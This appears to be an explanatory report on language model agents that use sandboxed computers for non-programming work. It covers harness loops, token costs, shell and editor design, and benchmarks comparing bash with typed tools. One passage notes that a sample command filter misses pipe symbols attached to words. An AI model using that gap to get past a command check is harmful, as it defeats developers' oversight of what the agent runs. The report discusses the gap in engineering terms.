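# Language Model Agents in Sandboxed Computers for Tasks Other Than Programming: Tools, Turn Limits and Token Budgets

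## From a single answer to a loop with a computer

A language model agent with a sandbox is a language model that works on a task using its own isolated virtual computer. A program around the model passes its commands to the computer, returns the output and calls the model again, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Researchers first worked seriously on such systems to repair software. Since 2025, companies and researchers have also used them for mathematics, science questions, long documents and office tasks, and researchers have begun to test in a small number of experiments whether the computer helps with these tasks.

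### What goes into the model and what comes out

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into a sequence of integers, each of which points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces more integers one at a time, and software converts them back into text. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, and the input and output together must fit within it.

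In plain prompting, a single call gives the model the task as text and returns its answer. The model may write pages of reasoning before answering, but it receives no new information while doing so.

A tool call opens that closed process. It is a structured request in the model's output, such as the name "shell" followed by a command, a working directory and a time limit. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that the model only proposes the call, and other software has to run it. That software, called the harness or, by some researchers, the scaffold, offers the tools, runs the loop and enforces the limits. Models learn when to make a request and how to word it by training on examples of tools in use and their effects.

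A typed tool takes named parameters and does one predefined thing, such as returning the weather alerts for a given US state. A shell takes any command line, which makes it far more flexible but leaves more room for mistakes.

The commands run in a sandbox, usually a Linux container isolated from its host machine. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a sandbox keeps its files, running processes and memory between calls, so a script the model saves early in a run is still there later. The sandbox also keeps its share of the hardware while the model generates text, when the processors are almost idle. When Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on a benchmark of command-line tasks, processor time and memory made up between 16.4% and 74.2% of the total cost, depending on the model.

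### The loop, step by step

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, built a deliberately bare version of this setup for tasks other than programming. Their sandbox holds a Python interpreter and some scientific libraries, and the model gets a shell, a file editor and a tool called "finish". A run goes like this:

1. The harness prepares the sandbox, copies in any documents the task needs, and sends the model the task with a description of the tools.
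2. The model responds with a tool call.
3. If the call is "finish", the loop ends. This is the submit action, by which the agent declares that it is done.
4. Otherwise the harness runs the call in the sandbox and collects whatever comes back, error messages included.
5. The harness appends the call and its result to the history and sends the whole history to the model again.
6. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model calls "finish" or the number of turns reaches a maximum, which Cheng and colleagues set at 100.
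7. The harness reads the answer from a file at an agreed place in the sandbox.

In this report, a turn is one model response, together with the tool call it makes and the result. A trajectory is the whole record of an attempt, from prompt to end. Usage varies across the field, which matters when interpreting limits. Bolin, for example, uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

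Because of step 5, the model rereads a growing history at every turn. If the prompt has p tokens and each turn adds a tokens, the transcript after n turns is p + na tokens long, counting every token once. Over all its calls, the model has read np + a·n(n − 1)/2 tokens of input, which grows with the square of the number of turns. The cumulative tokens are this input plus what the model wrote. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 20 turns of 500 tokens each, the transcript is 11,000 tokens long, but the model has read 115,000. Providers reduce the computation by caching. As Bolin explains, when the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation, and the work of running the model then grows roughly in proportion to the transcript's length. Caching doesn't free space in the context window, so a long run can still fill it. Many harnesses then use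 context compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary so that the run can continue.

### Three sentences about medieval history

One trajectory that Cheng and colleagues publish shows the loop on a non-programming task. The model had to write three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and shared no words.

This assignment is awkward for a system that reads word pieces as integers and writes from left to right. In turn 3 the model used the file editor to write a short script with one function to count the characters in a sentence and another to list its words. In turn 4 it ran the script on a draft, which failed both conditions because its sentences were 90, 95 and 91 characters long and the first two both contained the word "the". By turn 12 the model had changed its approach and written a program to test every combination of candidate sentences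 on political, religious and legal themes. In turn 13 it ran the program and found 363 sets that met both conditions. It then only had to put one set in the answer file and call "finish".

A single response might have contained roughly the same draft as turn 4, with no measurement to expose the fault. The loop let the model measure the draft and then act on the result. However, the script checked only what it could count, not whether the history was good or the sentences were well written.

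The standing instructions in this experiment also required the model to write code to a file and run it, and forbade it to fill in an answer directly. Cheng and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as emerging naturally from contact with the computer. That is a fair description of the search over combinations, which nobody had specified, but less so of the use of a script, since the instructions called for one.

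### What the computer adds

Cheng and colleagues single out three capabilities: running code, accessing outside resources and managing files. Each has its own use in tasks that look at first like pure question answering.

Outside resources mattered in a chemistry task that gave the model only the names of compounds and asked for properties of the molecules. The sandbox started without Java or OPSIN, a library that converts chemical names into molecular structures, so the model installed Java and then OPSIN. Network access also carries risks, since a container with an open connection can leak data or credentials. Xu and colleagues route all outgoing traffic from OpenAI's hosted containers through a proxy that allows only approved destinations.

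When the task was to extract facts from industry reports of more than 100,000 tokens, the reports were stored as files in a folder. The model searched them for a keyword, printed the lines around the matches, and wrote a script to collect the relevant sentences, so most of the text never entered the context window.

How models use the computer varies by subject. Among the models that coped well with the sandbox, 43.4% of turns in mathematics involved numerical computation, while chemistry had the highest share of turns involving outside resources, at 18.4%.

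### Where the setup came from

The loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied language models' ability to reason in writing, known as chain-of-thought, separately from their ability to choose actions in an environment. *ReAct* combined the two by expanding the set of actions an agent can choose from. At time t, an agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), the sequence of its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set A. *ReAct* enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is called a "thought". It adds text to the context for later steps to use, but doesn't change anything outside the model or return an observation.

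Yao and colleagues tested the idea with PaLM-540B, a Google model, on HotpotQA and Fever. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In Fever, the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. The model could type three commands: one to search for a page and get its first five sentences, one to find the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish", to submit its answer. It learned the format from worked examples in the prompt, six for HotpotQA and three for Fever. For the comparison conditions, they removed the thoughts, the actions or both from those examples.

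| Method | Written reasoning | Wikipedia tools | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | no | no | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | yes | no | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | no | yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | yes | yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |

The loop scored lower than plain prompting on one benchmark and higher on the other. To explain the difference, the ReAct paper examines 200 trajectories. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures under chain-of-thought and none under ReAct. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain-of-thought, and included cases in which the model kept repeating the same steps. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, partly because the search tool was weak by design. The best scores on the two benchmarks, 35.1% and 64.6%, came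 from hybrids that switched between the loop and a majority vote over many chain-of-thought answers.

Yao and colleagues also reported large gains in text games and simulated shopping. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes their explanation, attributing performance in such sequential tasks to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problem rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. This objection applies more to the prompting method than to the loop, because developers now train models to make tool calls, and the system prompt that Cheng and colleagues used contains no worked examples.

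The shell and the file editor came from software engineering. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) adopted the alternation of thought and action and gave the model a Linux shell with purpose-built commands for viewing and editing files. On SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from Python projects, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% this way, compared with 1.31% when it had to write the repair in a single response with relevant files pasted into the prompt. The agent cost about twelve times as much per solved problem. Both percentages are pass@1 scores, from one attempt at each problem. Many papers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which rises with k even though the model stays the same.

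*OpenHands* (2024) presented a similar open platform, in which the agent runs shell commands and Python in a sandbox and the software keeps a chronological record of every action and observation. The platform was already meant for analysts as well as programmers.

Commercial products followed. In July 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) advertised a system that completes tasks "using its own computer", such as preparing client briefings and slide decks. Two months later Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) announced that the company had renamed the harness behind Claude Code, its programming agent, because staff had been using it for research, video creation and note-taking. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had for some time called Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool.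 Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) introduced a version presented as a general agent, which works in a folder of the user's files and is built on the same foundations as Claude Code.

By July 2026, more than 90% of Cowork use was for tasks other than software development, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. Anthropic made the product for such work, so a high share is expected, but it does show that the demand exists. In October, Google released a workplace agent that writes and runs code (CBS News, *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent*, 2026). In November, Microsoft began to offer agents their own cloud-hosted PCs (Hale, *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, 2026).

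### Two open questions

The popularity of agents with computers is poor evidence that the computer improves their answers. Cheng and colleagues note that commercial agents combine the bare environment with ready-made capabilities and much other tuning, so nobody can tell which part produced a good result. They therefore used a stripped-down sandbox and compared it with plain prompting for the same models. In mathematics alone, the difference ranged from a gain of 15.5 percentage points for one model to a loss of 13.5 for a smaller one. Controlled experiments are therefore needed for each task and model to determine what the setup contributes beyond the model itself.

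The other question is how much the limits on a run affect the score. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever, and had reason to think that more steps would have helped little: only 0.84% and 1.33% of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer, respectively, had used all the steps. Yang and colleagues stopped at four dollars per task. Cheng and colleagues allowed 100 turns and, for most tasks, a trajectory of 65,536 tokens. Under a 100-turn limit, an agent that needs 120 turns fails, and so does an agent stuck in a loop. The published score counts both as failures and doesn't show whether more turns would have helped.

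## The shell and the file editor

Agents in a sandbox do most of their work through a shell and a file editor. Cheng and colleagues released their experimental setup as a software package, LLM-in-Sandbox. They adapted the sandbox from R2E-Gym, a framework for agents that repair software. Anthropic publishes specifications for a very similar shell and editor, which developers can attach to its Claude models. Seemingly minor rules in these specifications determine, for example, whether a command finds a file the model wrote one turn earlier.

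### What carries over from one command to the next

The shell in LLM-in-Sandbox is bash, the usual command interpreter on Linux. The tool's only parameter is the command to run, and each call accepts one command. To run several in a row, the model has to join them on one line with `&&`, which runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded, or with a semicolon, which runs it regardless. If the model joins "go to the folder drafts" and "delete everything here" with a semicolon and the folder doesn't exist, the shell deletes the contents of whatever folder it was already in. Joining commands saves turns, but the model sees the output only at the end and can't react to a failure halfway through.

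Joined commands also get past simple safety filters. The sample filter in Anthropic's *Bash tool* rejects a pipe symbol that stands alone but misses one attached to a word, as in `cat data.txt|grep x`. Anthropic calls the filter a tripwire for obvious mistakes and relies instead on isolating the whole session.

Files and installed packages remain after the command that created them ends, because they are stored on the sandbox's disk. Shell state includes the working directory (the folder where commands run) and environment variables (named settings that programs read). This state belongs to the running bash process and disappears when that process ends.

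In a persistent session, the harness starts one bash process and sends every command to it. If the model moves to the folder /tmp, its next command runs there. Cheng and colleagues use this kind of session, which also keeps a virtual environment (a private set of Python packages for one project) activated. The session doesn't keep a Python script's variables after the script finishes, so a model that extracts figures from 40 reports has to save them to a file or extract them again.

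The drawback is that old state keeps affecting new commands. A change of folder in turn 4 still applies in turn 40, when the model may no longer account for it or context compaction may have removed it from the history. A file name that worked earlier can then refer to no file or, worse, to a different file with the same name.

### Commands that never end

A person at a terminal can see that a command has finished when the prompt comes back. A harness reading from a live bash process gets no such signal, because the output stream stays open after each command. Anthropic's sample code therefore adds an instruction to print a random marker after each command, and reads the output until the marker appears. According to the *FAQ* for mini-SWE-agent, a simplified successor to SWE-agent, every method its developers tried was unreliable, including watching process numbers and waiting for the prompt.

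The marker never arrives if a command waits for keyboard input, as a password prompt or an interactive text editor does, so the harness needs a deadline. Anthropic's sample code waits 30 seconds, then kills the shell and everything the command started, and opens a new shell. The model receives the message "command did not finish within 30 seconds" without being told that the working directory and environment variables are gone. Its next command can therefore fail for a reason that appears nowhere in its history. A developer who copies this code would do well to mention the restart in the message.

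LLM-in-Sandbox has a soft timeout of 10 seconds, after which the command keeps running and the model can either keep waiting or interrupt it. This suits long computations and installations because no work is lost, but each decision takes another model response. mini-SWE-agent's developers also found that interrupting a command can disturb the shell and corrupt the output of later commands.

How long a command takes also depends on how busy the machine is. Li and colleagues ran ten tool calls ten times each under three allocations of processors and memory. With smaller allocations, the calls took longer and their durations varied more. A calculation that takes 8 seconds on an idle machine can therefore exceed a 10-second limit on a busy one, and the model may then give up on a sound method.

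### Too much output, or none

A command's output goes into the history, which the model rereads at every turn, so harnesses cut long output. LLM-in-Sandbox truncates it at a maximum length. Anthropic's interface rejects requests that are too large but doesn't truncate output, so developers have to do it themselves. Anthropic's sample code keeps the first 100 lines and adds a note with the total number of lines.

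Keeping only the beginning of a command's output can cut off important information. When a Python program fails, for example, the line that names the error comes last. A model can avoid this by sending the output to a file and reading only the part it needs.

SWE-agent's search commands used a stricter rule. If a search found more than 50 matches, they returned none of them and suggested a more specific query. When a command printed nothing, which a model might take for a failure, the harness reported that the command had run successfully without output.

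### A fresh shell for every command

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, does not use a persistent session. Its 91 tasks come from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks and including materials such as chat exports, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the benchmark with its own harness. The company's *Stirrup* (2025) introduced this harness as a way to let models decide how to work instead of following a fixed procedure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the full instructions that the agent receives.

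The agent has a single tool for running commands and code. Each command starts in the same home folder and keeps no shell state from the previous one, though files persist. According to the instructions, an agent that relies on an earlier change of folder will be "silently operating in the wrong place", so it should use full file paths or change folder and run the program in the same command. The agent can write to its home folder and a temporary folder, but it can only read the source documents, so a faulty script can't damage them.

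The network is off, so attempts to install packages fail. The instructions quote the error messages from a blocked connection, such as "Could not resolve host", and tell the agent not to retry or look for a workaround. Without that warning, a model used to having network access might waste many turns trying other download sites. Each command times out after 20 minutes, so the agent has to split longer jobs and save intermediate results.

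| | LLM-in-Sandbox | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Files | persist | persist |
| Working directory and environment variables | persist | reset after every command |
| Separate file editor | yes | no |
| Network | on | off |
| Extra packages | the model installs them | installation fails; many already present |
| Time limit per command | 10 seconds, soft | 20 minutes, hard |
| Turn limit | 100 | 500 |

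Running each command in its own process removes several of the faults described above. The command is finished when its process exits, and a bad command can kill only its own process. However, the model has to name the folder every time. mini-SWE-agent's developers report that some models, including Claude, do this without being asked.

Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes, is also moving toward independent commands. It recommends that developers switch off the persistent session that its software provides by default, and it plans to change the default in a future release. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has one tool for single commands and another for a persistent session, according to Inspect's *Standard Tools*. The case for independent commands is based on engineering experience rather than a controlled comparison of scores.

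### Four editing commands

The editors of LLM-in-Sandbox and Anthropic have the same four commands:

- `view` shows a file with line numbers, or only a given range of lines. For a folder, it lists the contents, in LLM-in-Sandbox down to two levels.
- `create` writes a new file with the text that the model supplies. In LLM-in-Sandbox it fails if the file already exists.
- `str_replace` takes an old passage and a new one, finds the old passage in the file and puts the new one in its place.
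- `insert` adds text after a given line number.

In an example from Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the user reports a syntax error in a short program. The model views the file. Line 19, `for num in range(2, limit + 1)`, lacks its final colon, so the model calls `str_replace` with that line as the old text and the same line plus a colon as the new text. The application finds one match, makes the change and returns "Successfully replaced text at exactly one location."

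The old text has to match the file character for character, including spaces and indentation, and Anthropic tells developers to accept an edit only if there is exactly one match. This prevents edits based on wrong or outdated text. If the model misquotes a sentence it read 30 turns ago, or a script has changed that sentence since, the search finds nothing and the file stays unchanged. A command to replace "line 19" would overwrite whatever was now on that line.

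Because of the same strictness, one missing space makes an edit fail with "No match found", even when the intended place is obvious. An edit also fails when the old text appears more than once. If a contract says "within 30 days" in three clauses and the model tries to change one of them, the editor returns an error with the number of matches and an instruction to give more context. The model then has to copy enough of the surrounding clause to make the passage unique. Long replacements use many tokens, because the model has to write out the old text as well as the new.

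The other commands have weaker protection. `insert` takes a line number, so if the model has just added five lines at the top of the file, every line number it saw earlier is off by five. The editor's rule against creating a file that already exists prevents it from accidentally overwriting the file, but a shell command can still do so without warning. Anthropic's first version of the editor, from October 2024, had an undo command, which the company removed in the April 2025 version for Claude 4. Its documentation now advises developers to have the application make backups.

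None of the four commands checks whether the new text is correct. The model can test a program by running it, but it has no similarly quick test for a report or a contract. The editor also handles only plain text, while much office work is done in word-processor files, spreadsheets and slides. An agent usually edits those by writing a script that uses a library for the file type, and AA-Briefcase's sandbox includes Python libraries for all three.

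### The interface tests of 2024 and the return to bash

In 2024 a good editor made a large difference. Yang and colleagues tested the parts of SWE-agent's interface with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming problems from SWE-bench. SWE-agent's editor replaced a range of lines given by number and then showed the result. It also ran a syntax check and discarded any edit that introduced a serious error. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and the harness shortened all but the last five command outputs to one line each. The researchers changed or removed one part at a time, and separately ran an agent that had only the shell.

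| Version of the interface | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0 |
| No editor | 10.3 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7 |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |
| Shell only | 11.0 |

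The agent without an editor solved 31 problems and the agent with only a shell solved 33, compared with 54 for the complete version. Removing the editor alone lowered the score about as much as removing the whole interface. Without the editor, the model had to rewrite entire files or use search-and-replace commands, which are awkward for changes of several lines and give no feedback. The smaller effects are less certain, because a score of 18% on 300 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could account for differences of two or three points.

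The model solved fewer problems with an added search command that showed matches one at a time, as many programs for people do, than with no search commands at all. It tended to step through every match until it reached its spending limit or filled its context window.

Even with the complete interface, 51.7% of trajectories on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. A failed edit may cause further failures, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but the problems on which a first edit fails are probably also harder than average.

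Members of the same team later concluded that stronger models no longer needed most of this. Bash is the only tool in their mini-SWE-agent, which runs each command independently and has about 100 lines of Python in its agent code. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 problems. This result can't be compared directly with the 18% from 2024, because both the model and the problems differ. It shows that a high score doesn't require a special editor, though one might still help. The maintainers of SWE-bench now have a separate leaderboard where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models and not from their harnesses.

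For tasks other than programming, an editor probably matters less than it did for SWE-agent, which spent most of its later turns changing existing code. In the snippets that Cheng and colleagues print from three non-programming trajectories, the model uses the editor only to create new scripts, which a shell can also do. The editor's description also adds a small, fixed number of input tokens to every request. For recent Claude models, Anthropic puts this number at 974, compared with 325 for the shell.

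### One image for everything, or one for each task

A container starts from an image, a stored copy of a file system with the operating system and installed programs. Software benchmarks often need a separate image for each task, because each task involves a particular version of a project and the libraries that version requires. Cheng and colleagues put the storage for SWE-Gym, a dataset for training software agents, at 6 terabytes. SWE-Smith, another such dataset, takes 295 gigabytes, and SWE-bench Verified takes 257 gigabytes.

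LLM-in-Sandbox uses a single image of about 1.1 gigabytes for all its non-programming tasks. The image includes Python and scientific libraries, and the model installs anything else it needs. The download is about 400 megabytes, according to the project page, and a user fetches it only once. Each running container takes about 50 megabytes of memory when idle and 200 at its peak, so 512 containers at once need roughly 100 gigabytes, or 5% of the memory of the server that Cheng and colleagues used.

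The comparison with 6 terabytes somewhat overstates the benefit of the shared image's design, because the saving comes as much from the kind of task. A competition mathematics problem doesn't depend on a particular version of a software project, so it would never have needed its own image. When Cheng and colleagues tested their models on SWE-bench Verified, they used R2E-Gym's sandbox setup for that benchmark instead of their general image.

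Installing packages on demand also uses some of the model's turns during the run, and every run that needs the same package has to install it again. The package server may offer different versions on different days, so two runs of the same task can have different tools and different outcomes. The main advantage is that nobody has to predict which packages each task will need.

AA-Briefcase falls between these designs. All its sandboxes share a large set of preinstalled software, including LibreOffice, text recognition and a typesetting system, and each one adds the source files for one week of a project. Agents don't have to install these tools, and every model has the same ones. But the network is off, so an agent that needs any other program has to write it or do without.

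### Installing Java to read a chemical name

In the chemistry task that provided only the names of compounds, the model installed software as it needed it. A systematic chemical name encodes a molecule's structure, but most chemistry software needs the structure in a more explicit form. A common one is SMILES, which writes a molecule as a line of characters, with letters for atoms and symbols for bonds and branches. The published snippets cover five of the first 18 turns.

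In turn 1 the model installed RDKit, a Python library for working with molecules, but the library wouldn't load because it conflicted with the sandbox's version of NumPy. The obstacle was the shared image, since a chemistry image prepared in advance would have contained compatible versions.

By turn 8 the model had switched to another approach and was installing a Java runtime, the software that runs Java programs, with `apt-get install -y default-jre`. The `-y` option confirms the installation in advance. Without it, the installer could have waited for a reply and left the shell hanging.

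The model needed Java to run OPSIN, the name converter. In turn 12 it looked up OPSIN's latest release on GitHub and found version 2.8.0, which it installed in turn 14 through the system's package manager. In turn 18 it ran the converter on a file of names and got back a structure as a SMILES string beginning `NCC(CCCCCN1`. The snippets end before the model's answer, so they don't show whether it predicted the properties correctly.

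Cheng and colleagues describe this as the model acquiring tools autonomously. They had invited it to install packages in their standing instructions, but they didn't mention Java or OPSIN, and the model changed its approach on its own after RDKit failed. The detour used a fairly large number of turns. This trajectory needed 18 to obtain a structure, while the models that coped well with the sandbox averaged 12.6 for a whole trajectory across all six kinds of task.

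Java and OPSIN were installed on disk, so they would have remained available even if every command had run in a fresh shell. The run also needed network access. In AA-Briefcase's sandbox, the attempts to install RDKit and OPSIN and the lookup on GitHub would all have failed. Java is already installed there, but the model would have had to work out the structures itself or write its own converter.

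## A general shell against specialised tools

An office agent doesn't have to work through a shell. Its developers can instead write a tool for each operation it needs, such as posting a message to a chat channel or reading a spreadsheet. To compare the two approaches, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave the same office tasks to two models through five interfaces. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and the models were Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The interfaces were:

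- Typed tools only, from a fixed catalogue.
- Bash plus the typed tools.
- Bash only.
- Bash with saved tools. A folder persists from one task to the next, and the instructions encourage the model to save scripts there for later use.
- Programmatic tool calling. The model writes a short Python program that can call the typed tools as functions but can't act in any other way.

The task text, basic instructions and stopping rules were the same throughout. Only the last two interfaces came with extra instructions.

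### Two simulated workplaces

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with four internal websites: GitLab for code, ownCloud for files, Plane for task management and RocketChat for messages. A language model plays the coworkers, whom the agent can message for information. One task is to screen résumés in ownCloud against hiring requirements in RocketChat. Each task has several checkpoints, and an agent that passes only some of them gets partial credit. Mak and colleagues used 174 of the 175 tasks.

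Their other source of tasks was professional analysis. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, had bankers, consultants and lawyers act out 33 client projects over five to ten days each. Each project produced 166 files on average, and the professionals wrote 480 tasks that depend on those files. They estimated that a task would take an experienced person 1.8 hours on average. Most tasks require a written answer, which a language model grades against about four yes-or-no criteria.

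### The scores

The tables show the average score per task with its 95% confidence interval, the cumulative tokens and the estimated cost.

TheAgentCompany, 174 tasks:

| Interface | Opus 4.8 score (%) | Tokens | Cost | GPT-5.5 score (%) | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 (38.7–51.0) | 945,000 | $1.20 | 45.3 (39.3–51.3) | 465,000 | $0.66 |
| Bash plus typed tools | 67.2 (61.3–73.0) | 569,000 | $0.55 | 66.3 (60.3–72.2) | 508,000 | $0.60 |
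| Bash | 69.4 (63.7–74.9) | 264,000 | $0.37 | 67.1 (61.4–72.7) | 377,000 | $0.56 |
| Bash with saved tools | 67.1 (61.2–72.7) | 249,000 | $0.35 | 66.4 (61.0–71.8) | 436,000 | $0.61 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9 (46.8–59.1) | 406,000 | $0.64 | 45.1 (39.2–51.2) | 242,000 | $0.54 |

APEX-Agents, 480 tasks:

| Interface | Opus 4.8 score (%) | Tokens | Cost | GPT-5.5 score (%) | Tokens | Cost |
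|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 41.1 (37.4–44.8) | 397,000 | $0.73 | 39.8 (36.1–43.4) | 328,000 | $0.52 |
| Bash plus typed tools | 47.2 (43.5–50.8) | 396,000 | $0.60 | 45.5 (41.8–49.3) | 257,000 | $0.42 |
| Bash | 48.5 (44.9–52.2) | 215,000 | $0.48 | 44.6 (40.8–48.3) | 176,000 | $0.40 |
| Bash with saved tools | 46.9 (43.3–50.7) | 237,000 | $0.50 | 45.9 (42.2–49.7) | 228,000 | $0.44 |
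| Programmatic tool calling | 40.1 (36.5–43.7) | 337,000 | $0.61 | 37.8 (34.2–41.5) | 256,000 | $0.48 |

Bash scored higher than the typed tools with both models on both benchmarks, and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. The tasks were the same for every interface, so the most precise comparison is task by task. Averaged over the two models, bash scored 24.6 points higher on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7).

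Adding the typed tools to bash changed the score by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany (−3.0 to 1.9) and −0.2 on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to 1.9). The tools may have helped or hurt by a point or two, but they made no large difference to a model that already had a shell.

The saved tools also produced no measurable gain, although the models used them. Models used the most popular one, a script for extracting text from documents, in 254 of the 960 runs on APEX-Agents. On that benchmark, runs that used a saved tool consumed an average of 63,000 more tokens than runs on the same tasks with plain bash.

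### How one command saves tokens

An agent that screens résumés with typed tools has to load their full text into its history, which it rereads at every turn. With bash, the agent can write one command that downloads all the files, extracts their text and prints only the lines about a required qualification.

The models usually combined operations in a single call. On TheAgentCompany, 94.3% of bash calls did this in some way, and the median call contained four commands. On APEX-Agents, the median call had 12 lines of code, and calls were usually small programs for analysing files.

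On TheAgentCompany, the median run made slightly fewer calls with bash than with typed tools (12.8 against 14.0), but the text of the calls and their results shrank from 19,600 tokens to 9,000. Most of this reduction came from shorter results. On APEX-Agents, the median number of calls fell more, from 13.0 to 7.5.

On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 used more than twice as many tokens with bash plus typed tools as with bash alone, probably because the model receives the descriptions of all 60 tools again at every turn. The number of calls and the length of their results were similar across the two interfaces.

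### Programs restricted to the catalogue

Programmatic tool calling provides much of this saving without a shell. Suppose an agent has to find which of 100 customers owes the most. With direct calls, it requests 100 balances, and all of them enter its history. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a program that calls the balance tool 100 times, compares the results and prints one name. The harness runs the program in a restricted environment and returns only the printed output.

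Calling tools from a program helps when a task needs many calls. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make many independent calls at once. When it called the tools directly, it always made the full set for up to 70 calls, but only 75% of the time for 72 and never for 100. When it used a program, it always made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 either way, so not all models have this limit.

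On a broader test of 309 items, 11 of 14 models did at least as well with programs as with direct calls. The other three lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed real line breaks, which crashed it. But the tools in this experiment were dummies that only returned their own arguments. An office agent often has to read one result before deciding what to do next, and the experiment didn't test that.

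Mak and colleagues did compare programs with direct calls to the same tools, with less impressive results. Programs raised the score by 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany (0.8 to 6.2) and changed it by −1.5 points on APEX-Agents (−3.9 to 0.9). On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of the model's program calls succeeded, compared with 93.3% of direct tool calls. A program that makes several calls has more ways to fail, and the model must predict what each tool will return.

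Programs that call the typed tools can loop, filter and keep intermediate results out of the context, just as shell commands can. They saved many tokens but closed only a small part of the 24.6-point gap with bash on TheAgentCompany. Unless the failed programs account for the rest, most of bash's advantage must come from actions that the catalogue didn't allow.

### What the catalogue left out

TheAgentCompany has no typed tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote the 60-tool catalogue themselves. It contains 54 tools for the four websites and six for local files, but none that can run a program. With these tools, no model could complete the engineering task of downloading the JanusGraph project, building it and starting it as a server. The differences between interfaces were largest in software engineering, though bash scored at least as high as the typed tools in every job category.

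*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) extended the same simulated company with a much larger catalogue, made by automatically converting the programming interfaces of several services into tools. It has 1,085 tools for GitLab, where Mak and colleagues had 19, and more than 18,000 in total. The agent used a search tool to find the ones it needed. On the tasks adapted from TheAgentCompany, it scored 5.39 points higher than an agent with a text-based browser, or 13.79 points higher when the researchers selected the right tools in advance. Specialised tools can therefore be a better way to reach a service than a browser, but this experiment doesn't show whether they beat a shell.

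*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of the shell from that of the access it provides. It tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms, ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. Across four models, agents with a ready-made set of tools succeeded on 33% to 39% of the tasks, while agents with a terminal succeeded on 73% to 79%. However, 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed an operation that none of the 83 ready-made ServiceNow tools offered, such as ordering from the company's service catalogue.

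The terminal still scored 15 to 22 points higher on the 444 tasks for which the necessary tools existed. A specialised tool may offer fewer options than the platform's own interface. A tool for creating a support ticket, for example, may accept only a handful of fields when the interface accepts dozens.

Bechard and colleagues then gave two of the models a single typed tool that could send any request to the platform, without a shell or files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 73.5% of the tasks with this tool and 72.7% with the terminal, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 79.2% and 78.7%. With Sonnet, the single tool cost $0.15 per task, compared with $0.56 for the terminal. With Opus, it cost $0.25, compared with $1.22. The problem with the narrow catalogues was that they limited which requests a model could make, and one flexible tool removed that limit as well as a shell did.

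The shell is still useful. Most of these tasks took only a few requests and involved little data. With the single tool, every response goes straight into the context, and changing 50 records takes at least 50 calls. Mak and colleagues didn't test a flexible typed tool, so nobody knows how much of bash's advantage on TheAgentCompany such a tool would have matched.

### Smaller gains in professional analysis

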